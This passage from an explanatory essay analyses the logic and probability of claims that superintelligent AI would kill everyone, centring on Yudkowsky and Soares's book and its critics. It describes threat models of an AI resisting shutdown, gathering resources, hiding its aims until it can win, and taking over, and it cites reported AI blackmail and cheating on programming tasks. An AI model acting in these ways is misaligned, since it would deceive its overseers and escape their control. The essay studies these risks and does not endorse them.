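# Conditional and unconditional claims that advanced AI will kill everyone

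## The claims and the people who make them

Some AI researchers, and many people outside the field, warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. They voice the warning in two forms, which share most of their words and mean different things. Here is one of each:

- If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die.
- AI will probably kill everyone.

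A conditional warning is a claim that a catastrophe will follow if somebody does a stated thing, which is called the condition. A flat forecast is a claim that the catastrophe will happen, or has a given chance of happening, with no condition.

A person can accept either claim and reject the other. A diplomat might find the arguments about superintelligence convincing but expect the great powers to ban it and enforce the ban. She would accept the conditional warning but reject the unconditional forecast, because she does not think anyone will build it. A biologist might see no special danger in superintelligence but expect some group to use much weaker AI to design and release a pathogen that kills everyone. He would accept only the forecast. Less unusual views can also lead someone to accept just one of the claims. An engineer who is sure that companies will build superintelligence, and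 who thinks there is a 60% chance of it killing everyone, will agree that AI will probably kill everyone, but not that everyone *will* die if somebody builds it.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work, including science and strategy. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but isn't superintelligent, because it can only play chess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the subject for two decades, uses a similar definition. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines superintelligence as AI that can substantially surpass humanity "in all strategically relevant activities", and gives economic, scientific and military work as examples.

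Several companies say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a capable person can. MIRI's *The Problem* gives reasons to expect that superintelligence would soon follow. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A developer can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be. And an AI that is good at AI research can speed up the development of its successor. MIRI often cites the precedent of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that in three days went from knowing nothing about the game to being able to beat any human.

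Speakers do not always use "superintelligence" so strictly. In October 2026 President Trump told the US government to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", according to Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026). A listener who takes the word in that sense will think the condition "if anyone builds superintelligence" was met years ago, and may reasonably wonder why the predicted deaths have not happened.

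### Alignment, and why its failure might be fatal

Alignment is the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. It is a problem because engineers train a modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They write a learning algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers inside a network until the outputs score well on whatever the engineers measure. The engineers can check the outputs far more easily than the goals, if any, behind them.

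MIRI divides the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. Inner alignment means getting that goal into the system at all, which MIRI considers the deeper problem. MIRI compares this to evolution, in which natural selection favoured whatever spread genes but produced people with a taste for sugar and fat, who went on to invent junk food.

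A widely used technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate an AI's outputs and then trains the AI to produce outputs that people would rate highly. That works only as far as the raters can tell good work from bad. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, conceded in 2023 that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", a passage that MIRI quotes. MIRI adds that engineers normally get a technology right by fixing it after it fails, and that with a superintelligence there may be no second attempt. "Current methods" in a conditional warning means roughly this routine of training, testing and patching.

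Researchers who expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill people argue that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and control, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. A system with a goal its makers never intended would therefore gather resources and remove obstacles, even if it did not hate people. Humans would be in its way because they need many of the same resources and could switch it off or build a rival system. MIRI argues that people could also die as a side effect, because fast-multiplying machinery might give off enough waste and heat to make the Earth uninhabitable. It compares the system to builders, who give no thought to the crabgrass on a construction site.

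### Who speaks

MIRI makes the conditional warning in its starkest form. Its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, and thinks that alignment research may need several generations to catch up. It asks governments to start by building an "off switch", which means tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and being able to shut that work down. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute propose a treaty along these lines that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

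MIRI's research leaders also put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments mount no aggressive response soon. Unlike the claim in the book's title, this estimate is conditional on that lack of response, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

People at MIRI have not always made their claims conditional. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) retells the episode. More recently Soares has put the risk above 50%, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026).

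Researchers inside the AI companies make both kinds of claim, often with lower probabilities. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, warned of permanently losing control if superintelligence came before more robust alignment. Jan Leike gave a range of 10% to 90% in 2023, when he was leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence.

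In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the best-known joint statement, a single sentence that many senior researchers signed: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It makes neither a conditional nor an unconditional claim that AI will kill everyone, and it gives no probability, which probably made it easier for people with very different views to sign it.

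Sceptics outside MIRI and the large companies have different doubts. Kraus, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal and security site Lawfare, found that its case depends on three unsettled questions. The journalist Ian Leslie, in another review, was unconvinced that superintelligence is imminent or that it would be likely to wipe out humanity if it came. A sceptic could hold either doubt without the other, and only the second challenges the conditional warning. Mechanize, an AI firm with a commercial stake in the matter, complains in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that its critics have no standard argument for it to answer, and treats the book as the nearest thing to one.

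### What the companies say they are building

These warnings are conditional on something that large companies are openly trying to do. OpenAI has been the most explicit about it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the company's *Ten years* (2025) that within another decade "we are almost certain to build superintelligence". By mid-2026 the company had named three aims, which TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* lists as an automated AI researcher, a faster economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth.

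Altman has since attached a condition to his near-certainty of 2025. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They call it imperative to go on building smarter AI, but they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". It is hard to tell how binding this condition will be. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, and what would happen to a company that didn't.

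Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also plans to keep developing AI, but more slowly. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, partly because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

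Two of the other large developers use the word "superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta to give everyone "personal superintelligence", as Mion (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Microsoft has a "humanist superintelligence" team under Mustafa Suleyman, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. A personal superintelligence may not be as capable as what MIRI means by the word.

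### Probability as a degree of belief

A weather service's 10% chance of rain can be checked by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast. No such record exists for superintelligence. A figure like Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly a person expects something, from 0 (sure that it will not happen) to 100% (sure that it will). Someone whose degree of belief is 10% should think 10 dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event happens. Nobody would be left to collect on a bet on extinction, but the scale means the same thing. Inside an AI lab, as Axios notes, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while an airline passenger told of a 10% chance of a crash would leave the plane.

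A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. To use round figures, suppose that 200 of a thousand adults smoke, and that 30 of the smokers and 8 of the 800 others will get lung cancer at some point in their lives. The risk is 15% for a smoker (30 in 200) and 3.8% for an adult picked at random (38 in 1,000). If half the smokers had never started, then at the same rates 15 of the 100 smokers and 9 of the 900 others would get lung cancer. The overall risk would drop to 2.4%, but a smoker's risk would still be 15%. A doctor who tells a teenager "if you smoke, your risk is 15%" isn't predicting whether the teenager will smoke.

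The same notation works for AI. Let D stand for "everyone dies from AI", and B for "someone builds superintelligence in the way the condition describes, within a stated period".

- P(B) is the chance of building.
- P(D|B), read as "the probability of D given B", is the chance if built.
- P(D) is the overall chance, all things considered.

Formally, P(D|B) = P(D and B) / P(B) when P(B) is not zero. For the original group of smokers, that is 30/1,000 divided by 200/1,000, or 15%, as before. A conditional warning is a claim about P(D|B), and an unconditional forecast is a claim about P(D). The diplomat at the start could put P(D|B) at 95% and P(D) at 2% without contradicting herself.

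The popular label P(doom), for a person's probability of AI catastrophe, often comes without this detail. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, once suggested a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years. Axios reported that Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The two figures are for different events, and neither comes with its author's assumptions about who builds what.

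The chance of disaster if advanced AI is built is not fixed either. Amodei objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it. MIRI could agree with that much, since it warns about superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and P(D|B) would be different for other methods. The dispute over all these claims is about what exactly a speaker asserts, how listeners hear it, and which form of the claim is honest when people disagree about what the developers will do.

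## What "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" asserts

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book shortens a sentence on its seventh page, which claims that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if "any company or group" in any country creates a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding" of the technology. A mostly approving reviewer quotes the sentence in *Book Review* and would add only the word "probably". Many other readers object to things that Yudkowsky and Soares never claim, such as that superintelligence will arrive soon.

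### Clause by clause

The claim covers "any company or group," so the builder's identity makes no difference. A cautious laboratory would get the same result as a reckless one, and it would reach people everywhere. Someone who thinks today's methods would be safe in the hands of one especially careful company therefore rejects the claim, but someone who thinks this company would stop before training anything it couldn't handle does not, because then the company never builds it. Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, draws this distinction in *The title is reasonable* (2025). He doubts that any company will be so careful, but he counts the hope that one will be as a possible objection to the book's second thesis, that governments should shut the work down, and not to the first.

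Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" to mean a mind that outthinks people at almost everything. They don't say when it will come, and they have some hope for narrow AI in medicine. Arnold takes the "it" in the title to mean an AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity. On his reading, an AI that couldn't beat us is not "it", so the only thing left to dispute is whether an AI that won would kill us. On Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition, one can also doubt that outthinking people is enough to defeat them, as Kraus does. He suggests that cheap language models could watch a stronger AI for signs of malice, and that a superintelligence might have to contend with billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people. A reader convinced by this disagrees with the book's claim, but a reader who only doubts that anyone will ever build a superintelligence does not,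 because the claim is about what happens if someone does.

**"Anything remotely like current techniques."** Yudkowsky and Soares, writing in 2025, describe the AI of that time as grown, not crafted, because engineers train it and can't work out how it will behave by reading the result. Arnold admits that the book is slightly unclear about where "current techniques" end. He takes the phrase to cover training so opaque that developers can't confidently guess how powerful the next system will be or how it will handle unusual cases. Someone who expects a shift to AI that engineers understand piece by piece therefore isn't disputing the claim.

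People who expect ordinary training, testing and patching to work on a superintelligence reject the claim that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) take this position in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize's essay criticizing the book. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and patched it.

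The authors do not always keep to this restriction. On page 74 they write that a mature AI's preferences are very unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained". Someone could accept the sentence on page 7 and still think this claim goes too far.

**"Anything remotely like the present understanding."** A researcher might expect interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to advance until developers can predict how the next generation of AI will behave. If she thinks companies will build superintelligence only after that, she can expect people to survive it without contradicting the thesis, because the builders would know far more than anyone does now. Modest progress would not be enough. In the discussion under his post, Arnold agreed that a few more years of interpretability work at the current rate would "fairly clearly" leave the condition satisfied. He describes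 a dispute over how much more understanding builders need as a disagreement of degree, and nobody in the discussion could say where the threshold lies.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" literally, so a million survivors would make the sentence false. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with it partly for this reason. He expects an AI takeover to kill most people, but puts the chance that it would kill literally everyone at very roughly 30%. He argues that an AI able to reach the resources of many galaxies would lose only about a third of a billionth of them for each year it waited before consuming the Earth, so even a very slight concern for humans might be enough for it to spare some. Soares replied that the size of the loss doesn't matter much, because the AI would still need a reason to accept it, and nobody knows how to give it one.

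### When is an "if" sentence true?

Logic textbooks usually start with the rule that "if A, then C" is true in every case except when A is true and C is false. By that rule, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is true if nobody ever builds it, and so is "if anyone builds it, everyone lives to be 200".

The rule also gives strange results for degrees of belief. A woman might think there is a 10% chance that somebody will build superintelligence in the way the thesis describes, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if somebody does. On the textbook reading, the thesis is true if nobody builds it (90%) or if somebody builds it and everyone dies (5%). She would therefore have to call herself 95% confident in Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, which is absurd when she thinks survival is as likely as death if somebody builds it.

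The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested a better test in 1929. He wrote that two people arguing about "if p, will q?" are adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and then arguing about q. The Ramsey test is to suppose that the "if" part is true, change your other beliefs only as much as that requires, and ask how likely the rest is. The woman's answer is 50%, her chance if built, P(D|B). She needs her 10% only to work out an overall chance.

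The test also shows why the authors need the long version of their sentence. Suppose you heard on the news only that a company had built a superintelligence. You might infer that somebody must have solved alignment, because governments would never have allowed it otherwise. You could then apply the Ramsey test to the bare title and conclude that you would probably live. The long version prevents this inference because you must also suppose that the builders' methods and knowledge are still much like today's.

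The wording of the title raises a related point. "Everyone dies" is a way of saying that everyone *will* die, but the book's subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. A well-known pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams shows that "will" and "would" can come apart:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everyone accepts the Oswald sentence with "did", because somebody certainly shot Kennedy. To accept the one with "would have", you need to believe that a second gunman was ready to shoot him if Oswald didn't. When a conditional uses "did" or "will", we treat the "if" part as news and update our picture of the world, whereas with "would" we imagine a change in the course of events and ask what it would have led to.

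Someone who trusts governments can therefore consistently believe that we will be fine if anyone builds superintelligence, because governments will hold it back until it is safe, but that we would all die if a company somehow built it tonight. The "would" claim matters more for deciding whether to forbid something, because that decision depends on what each choice would bring about. It also remains useful after a ban succeeds. If governments prevented superintelligence for a century, people would have little reason to say that everyone will die if someone builds it, but historians could still argue about whether everyone would have died if someone had built it.

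The two forms of the long thesis sentence mean nearly the same thing, because the sentence already specifies the methods and the understanding of AI, which a news report might otherwise lead us to revise. The subtitle specifies neither, so taken alone it is a claim about superhuman AI in general.

### The vial of poison

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, says that the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". It compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. An ambulance might get the friend to a brilliant doctor in time, and the doctor might improvise a cure that leaves the friend paralysed from the neck down, but nobody would think the shout dishonest for leaving that out.

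When someone shouts "Don't drink that! You'll die!" to a friend with a vial, the friend can tell from the vial and the first sentence that "You'll die!" means "You'll die if you drink that," even though it contains no "if". Written down without that context, "You'll die!" would look like an unconditional prediction.

The comparison also shows roughly how likely extinction must be for the claim to hold. Someone who thought the vial had a 60% chance of being fatal would be right to knock it out of the friend's hand, but would be exaggerating if they said "you'll die". The authors write that extinction is "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who commented on Arnold's post before he had finished the book, took them to be defending a probability above 98%. MIRI has also called extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with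 anything like current methods, a milder wording that someone who put the chance at 60% could accept.

The comparison is weak because we know what the poison does from people who have swallowed it, whereas nobody has ever built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence therefore has to come from theory about how training works, what goals it tends to produce, and what a very capable system would do with them. They answer that an outcome can be much easier to predict than its date or details, and they call the result of building superintelligence any time soon an "easy call". We can similarly predict that a wine glass dropped on a stone floor will break, without knowing how many pieces it will break into. But we know this from long experience with broken glasses, and critics deny that anyone has comparable knowledge about superintelligence.

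Several complaints about the title start from the fact that a shouted warning has to be short, while a 256-page book has room for an estimate of the risk and the reasons for it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company sets AIs about as able as its best researchers to work on alignment, and they invent a technique that no human had thought of. The company uses it to build a superintelligence, which turns out to be friendly. Arnold would say this doesn't refute the thesis, because if people survive by learning something useful first, the builders' understanding was no longer anything like today's. Greenblatt thinks this makes the claim too narrow. He sees handing research over to AIs as the default path, and believes that the authors intend "anything remotely like current techniques" to cover it. He also gave an extreme version, in which a million AIs somewhat smarter than humans each spend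 the equivalent of 100 years on the problem. It would be perverse to call what they learned the present understanding of AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the plan to fail at an earlier step. They argue that an AI able to make such discoveries "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy", and that in any case humans couldn't tell which of its proposed solutions were right. The blog Bayesian Investor objects that they dismiss the idea too confidently, given how many kinds of AI are possible. In one very rough calculation, Greenblatt put the chance that this route fails even to produce AIs fit to take over the safety work at about 70% if companies carry on as he expects, and 25% if they spend their safety effort well. He later thought the calculation partly too pessimistic.

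Success by this route would not contradict the literal wording of the sentence on page 7, but it would refute much of the book's case for a ban, which depends on there being no safe way to reach superintelligence with the help of AI.

*Methods have changed since 2025.* What counts as "current" changes over time. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers a way to think about how much change would matter. He arranges the discoveries behind today's chatbots as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the design that large language models use) in 2017, training with human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before they answer in 2024. A future AI might share a recent ancestor with today's systems or only a distant one.

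Alexander expects the first AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. He adds that even prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun, who thinks language models are the wrong approach, think the answer may lie within deep learning. A different kind of deep learning system would still be grown, and its makers might be no better at predicting it. So a new kind of AI doesn't by itself take its builders outside the condition, and neither does a new training method, such as having AI systems do the rating that people used to do. Arnold's test depends on how well developers can predict what training will produce.

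*AI takes over and lets people live.* If a superintelligence seized control of the world's governments, factories and armies but left humans alive with no say in what happens next, "everyone dies" would be false. Arnold is about 60% confident that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, and about 80% confident that the result would be "unrecoverably catastrophic". The 20-point difference is the probability he gives to unrecoverable catastrophes with survivors, which could include this one.

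Soares told Greenblatt that he would count more outcomes as death than Greenblatt does. His examples include an AI remaking humans into something that is to us what dogs are to wolves, and an AI selling digital copies of people to aliens. Greenblatt accepted most of that but said it made little difference, because he expects some people to be alive in the ordinary sense in most futures where AI takes over. He doesn't find this reassuring, since he cares mainly about the long-term future, and humanity would have lost control of it either way. So the third case determines whether the title is true, but not whether to build superintelligence. Anyone who gives a figure for P(D|B) should say which outcomes D includes.

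### Will the condition ever hold?

Some critics say that the thesis may be true but is irrelevant, because nobody will build superintelligence with the methods of 2025. A commenter raised this objection under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post reproducing a thread in which Yudkowsky asks for estimates of doom conditional on what people do. The post's author had recommended asking separately about superintelligence built soon with present techniques. The commenter replied that companies will use whatever techniques they have when they build it, so the answer could greatly overstate the real risk, and, worse, that people will quote it as though it described where the world is heading.

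Greenblatt accuses Arnold of a motte and bailey, which means asserting a bold claim and then defending a more modest one when challenged. The modest claim here is that everyone would die if a company scaled up current methods and built superintelligence directly, without learning anything more. The bold claim is that, on the current trajectory, everyone will die unless there is a miracle or a long pause, such as one of more than 15 years.

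Arnold conceded that his wording had been "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish", but not very. He said "anything remotely like" sets a high bar that the ordinary progress of the next few years won't clear. Another commenter thought the modest claim was close enough to the bold one to matter in practice, since most people have never heard that large training runs might kill them and would happily approve one.

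80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), which introduces a video about the book, gives the unconditional version of the argument, that "the current trajectory to superintelligent AI will kill everyone". The book uses a different condition on the page that mentions poison, where it says our loved ones will very probably die "if the international community doesn't intervene". That is true only if, without intervention, someone builds superintelligence before learning how to make it safe.

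The objection does not undermine the conditional warning, but it limits its use. If "current techniques" covers little more than the methods of 2025, the claim is easier to defend but less informative about the AI that companies will build. If it also covers everything that human and AI researchers are likely to invent along the way, the claim is much more informative, but the authors then have to show that all that research will fail. Most of the argument between Arnold and Greenblatt was about this.

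### Could anything refute it?

Defenders of a conditional claim can easily protect it from refutation if they can redefine the condition after the event. If a company built a superintelligence in 2030 and nobody died, a determined defender could reply that the company's understanding must have been very different from that of 2025, because otherwise everyone would be dead. Arnold comes close to allowing this reply when discussing survival through learning.

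The remedy is to settle beforehand what counts as current techniques, and Arnold's account of them is nearly precise enough to do it. If developers train a superintelligence without being able to predict how capable it will be or how it will act in unusual situations, and people are still alive a decade later, the thesis is false. Some cases would be borderline, but not all of them.

Barnett and colleagues object that the theory behind the claim makes no testable predictions about any AI that comes before superintelligence, which makes it "functionally unfalsifiable". They point out that millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train their chatbots to sound friendly, so friendliness is very weak evidence of what the system would do with more power. Barnett and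 colleagues think this reasoning would excuse any suspicion. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, they argue, but it's silly to take the idea seriously without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from existing systems. Their website lists six kinds of bad behaviour that they think fit a theory of "alien drives", including a Claude model resorting to blackmail, models cheating on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are human vices.

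They are right that the list does little to separate the two theories, since people blackmail and cheat as well. But if the thesis is true, we should still expect little evidence at this stage. Good behaviour from an AI too weak to overpower humanity is weak evidence of how it would behave once it could, because its situation will have changed. Similarly, if an engineer warns that a dam will burst at a water level it has never reached, both the warning and any reassurance that the dam will hold are untested, and either may be correct.

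The engineer, however, can point to laboratory tests on the same concrete. Barnett and colleagues want similar evidence for AI, and they argue that the transition itself should provide it. They compare a future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world either. If AI passes gradually through that middle range, people will see systems that can resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and will have time to learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect good behavior at that stage to be reassuring, since an AI that was planning ahead would behave well until it could be sure of winning. They may be right, but then well-behaved AI in the middle range would fit their theory and their critics' equally well. Their theory could be right even though no one can yet check it, but it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain of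 it. The unfalsifiability objection is therefore stronger against a confidence of 98% than against the claim that superintelligence might well kill everyone.

### The dispute over the title

Arnold answers three complaints about Yudkowsky and Soares's choice of title. The first is that it exaggerates. He replies that they have written consistently for years that they believe it, so it can't exaggerate their views. The second is that it is grossly overconfident. He says he sees no obvious mistakes in their reasoning, although he is less sure than they are. He sympathizes most with the third, that a stark and simple message will crowd out a more accurate one. He advises people with this worry to write the more accurate message, and he would welcome someone arguing in public that everyone would *probably* die.

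He also thinks the milder approach has already been tried. He says the two authors toned down their statements for about eight years because allies who thought them bad at public relations asked them to. Both believe that, as a result, people worried about AI risk supported OpenAI, which then set off a race.

Nanda agreed that the authors had acted reasonably given their beliefs and thought the book was probably good on balance, but he objected to how high they put the risk. He wrote that a claim of more than 20% would be much easier to defend and would be enough to justify many of the same policies. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* goes further. It considers an AI takeover plausible, but says that MIRI's overconfidence has damaged the credibility of the whole issue. Greenblatt worries that readers who check one strong claim and find the argument for it weak will dismiss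 the rest. He worries most about employees of AI companies, who could reduce the risk from the inside. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the authors print their thesis in bold in the introduction and then never argue for it.

Soares found much of this exasperating. He observed that several of his critics think it is reckless for companies to be building superintelligence at all, yet chose to spend their time on how the book treats their favourite counterarguments. Arnold compares the book to a hypothetical one from the 1950s called "Nuclear War Would Kill Us All". He thinks that book would have been wrong, since some people would probably survive a nuclear war, but that its author would have been no less reasonable for writing it.

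The analogy supports Yudkowsky and Soares's good faith, which their critics mostly grant, but it isn't evidence that the title is true. Arnold puts his confidence in the title's claim at 60%, so he could defend their choice of title but couldn't sincerely have chosen it himself. He wondered whether something closer to "If anyone builds it, everyone loses", a claim he believes, judging by his own estimates, would have won more allies.

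## How a conditional claim and an overall probability are connected

Calculating the overall probability of an outcome requires the probability that the condition holds, the probability of the outcome if it does, and the probability of the outcome if it doesn't. A conditional warning gives only the second. In the earlier example, a fifth of the adults smoked and had a 15% risk of lung cancer, and the rest had a 1% risk, so the overall risk was 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.038, or 3.8%.

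With AI, either somebody builds superintelligence in the way the condition describes within the stated period (B), or nobody does (not B). Everyone could die from AI in either case, so P(D) = P(D and B) + P(D and not B). The definition of conditional probability turns each part into a product:

P(D) = P(D|B) × P(B) + P(D|not B) × P(not B)

This is the law of total probability. Since P(not B) is 1 − P(B), the overall probability depends on three numbers: the chance that AI kills everyone if someone builds superintelligence in the way described, the chance that someone builds it that way, and the chance that AI kills everyone if nobody does.

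### Who knows about which number

The chance that superintelligence is built, P(B), depends partly on how hard it is to make, which AI researchers know most about, and partly on what people decide. Companies have to raise the money and buy the chips, and governments may step in. Economists and diplomats can help predict those decisions, but even long experience in alignment theory gives no special insight into whether the United States and China would keep to a treaty.

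Forecasts of AI progress cover only what companies could build. According to *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the results of a standing panel of experts, the average expert gave a 23% chance that by 2030 AI would outcompete any human software engineer, do years of research in days or weeks, and develop new cures for cancer by itself. A commenter thinks the organisers misreported the answers, but even a correct figure would leave out the chance that a government forbids companies to build such AI.

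The chance if built, P(D|B), depends on how training shapes an AI's goals, whether developers would notice if the goals were bad, and whether a hostile superintelligence could defeat everybody else. People who build AI don't always know the arguments about this. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the argument, described earlier, that almost any long-term goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. The experts who worried least about catastrophe also knew least about such arguments. The arguments may convince people who study them, or it may be that only worried people study them. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and only about a tenth of the people Field invited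 replied.

The third number, P(D|not B), covers every other way for AI to kill everyone, such as the engineered pathogen that worried the biologist at the start. Experts on pandemics and weapons probably know more about it than alignment researchers do. Some writers set it to zero. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) assume that AI poses no risk of extinction unless transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that beats people at every economically valuable task.

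That assumption is safer when B is broad than when it is narrow. Suppose B means building superintelligence using only the methods of 2025, and someone gives B a 10% chance and thinks it would be 95% likely to kill everyone. B then adds 9.5 percentage points to their overall probability. If they also expect companies to build superintelligence by newer methods, and so put P(D|not B) at 40%, that adds another 36 points. The total is 45.5%, mostly from cases that the narrow conditional warning doesn't cover. This is why Arnold and Greenblatt cared so much about what "current techniques" includes.

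### The same total from different beliefs

For simplicity, this example assumes for now that AI won't kill everyone if superintelligence isn't built, so P(D|not B) is zero. An economist and a treaty lawyer both put the chance of everyone dying from AI at 10%. The economist thinks companies will very probably build superintelligence (0.8) and that it will probably turn out fine (a 0.125 chance that everyone dies). The lawyer thinks governments will probably prevent it (a 0.125 chance that it gets built), but that if they fail, it will very probably kill everyone (0.8). Multiplying each person's two probabilities gives 0.1.

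The lawyer more or less accepts the conditional warning, and the economist rejects it. If they learned that a company was about to finish building a superintelligence, the economist's figure would rise to 12.5% and the lawyer's to 80%. A lasting ban would bring both figures to zero, but the economist would suspect that the world had lost something good.

The formula can also be used to find the chance of building that an overall forecast implies. Suppose a speaker puts the overall chance above 50% within ten years and, for illustration, the chance if built at 0.95. Dividing 0.5 by 0.95 gives about 0.53, so the speaker must put the chance of building above that. Anyone who makes this forecast is therefore also predicting that, more likely than not, somebody will build superintelligence within ten years despite all the warnings. Allowing for other ways AI could kill everyone lowers the threshold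 only a little. If the speaker gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone without superintelligence, the chance of building need only exceed 0.5.

A lower overall forecast puts a looser limit on how dangerous superintelligence would be if built. In September 2026, Hubinger put the overall chance above 10% within a decade. Someone who agrees and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that superintelligence will be built must put the chance that it kills everyone if built above 0.125. Someone who puts the chance of building it at 0.3 must put that chance above 0.33. Without knowing what Hubinger expects companies and governments to do, readers can't tell from his forecast how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be.

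Growiec and Prettner show the same thing with a longer chain. They use four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p1), that it takes over decision-making (p2), that its goals are bad for humans from the outset (p3), and that an AI whose goals were good at first can't be corrected when they go wrong later (p4). The probability of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

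p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, all four probabilities are 0.5 and the total probability of doom is 19%. In another, transformative AI is certain to arrive and the other three probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives a total of 20%. Dividing each total by p1, the probability that transformative AI arrives, gives the probability of doom if it does arrive, which is 37.5% in the first scenario and 19.5% in the second. The totals are almost equal, but the technology is about twice as dangerous in the first scenario. Growiec and Prettner label such scenarios with the names of well-known people, but warn that they chose the component probabilities themselves as illustrations.

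Sometimes a speaker gives enough detail to do the division. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* lists a figure of 40% for the founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. A note explains that the other 60% consists largely of "we can pause". If a pause accounted for 50 of those 60 points, his probability that superintelligence is built would be 0.5, and his probability of doom if it is built would be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A reader who saw only the 40% might conclude that he thinks superintelligence would probably be safe.

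### Given that somebody builds it, or if we made them build it now

P(D|B), the chance that everyone dies if a superintelligence is built, can differ a lot from the chance that everyone would die if we made a company build one now, because people choose when to build.

Mountain guides cancel trips when the avalanche forecast is bad. Suppose avalanches hit 1 in 10,000 of the trips that go ahead. That rate is little help in estimating the danger to a guide whose boss orders a trip tomorrow whatever the forecast, because guides cancelled the trips on most of the dangerous days.

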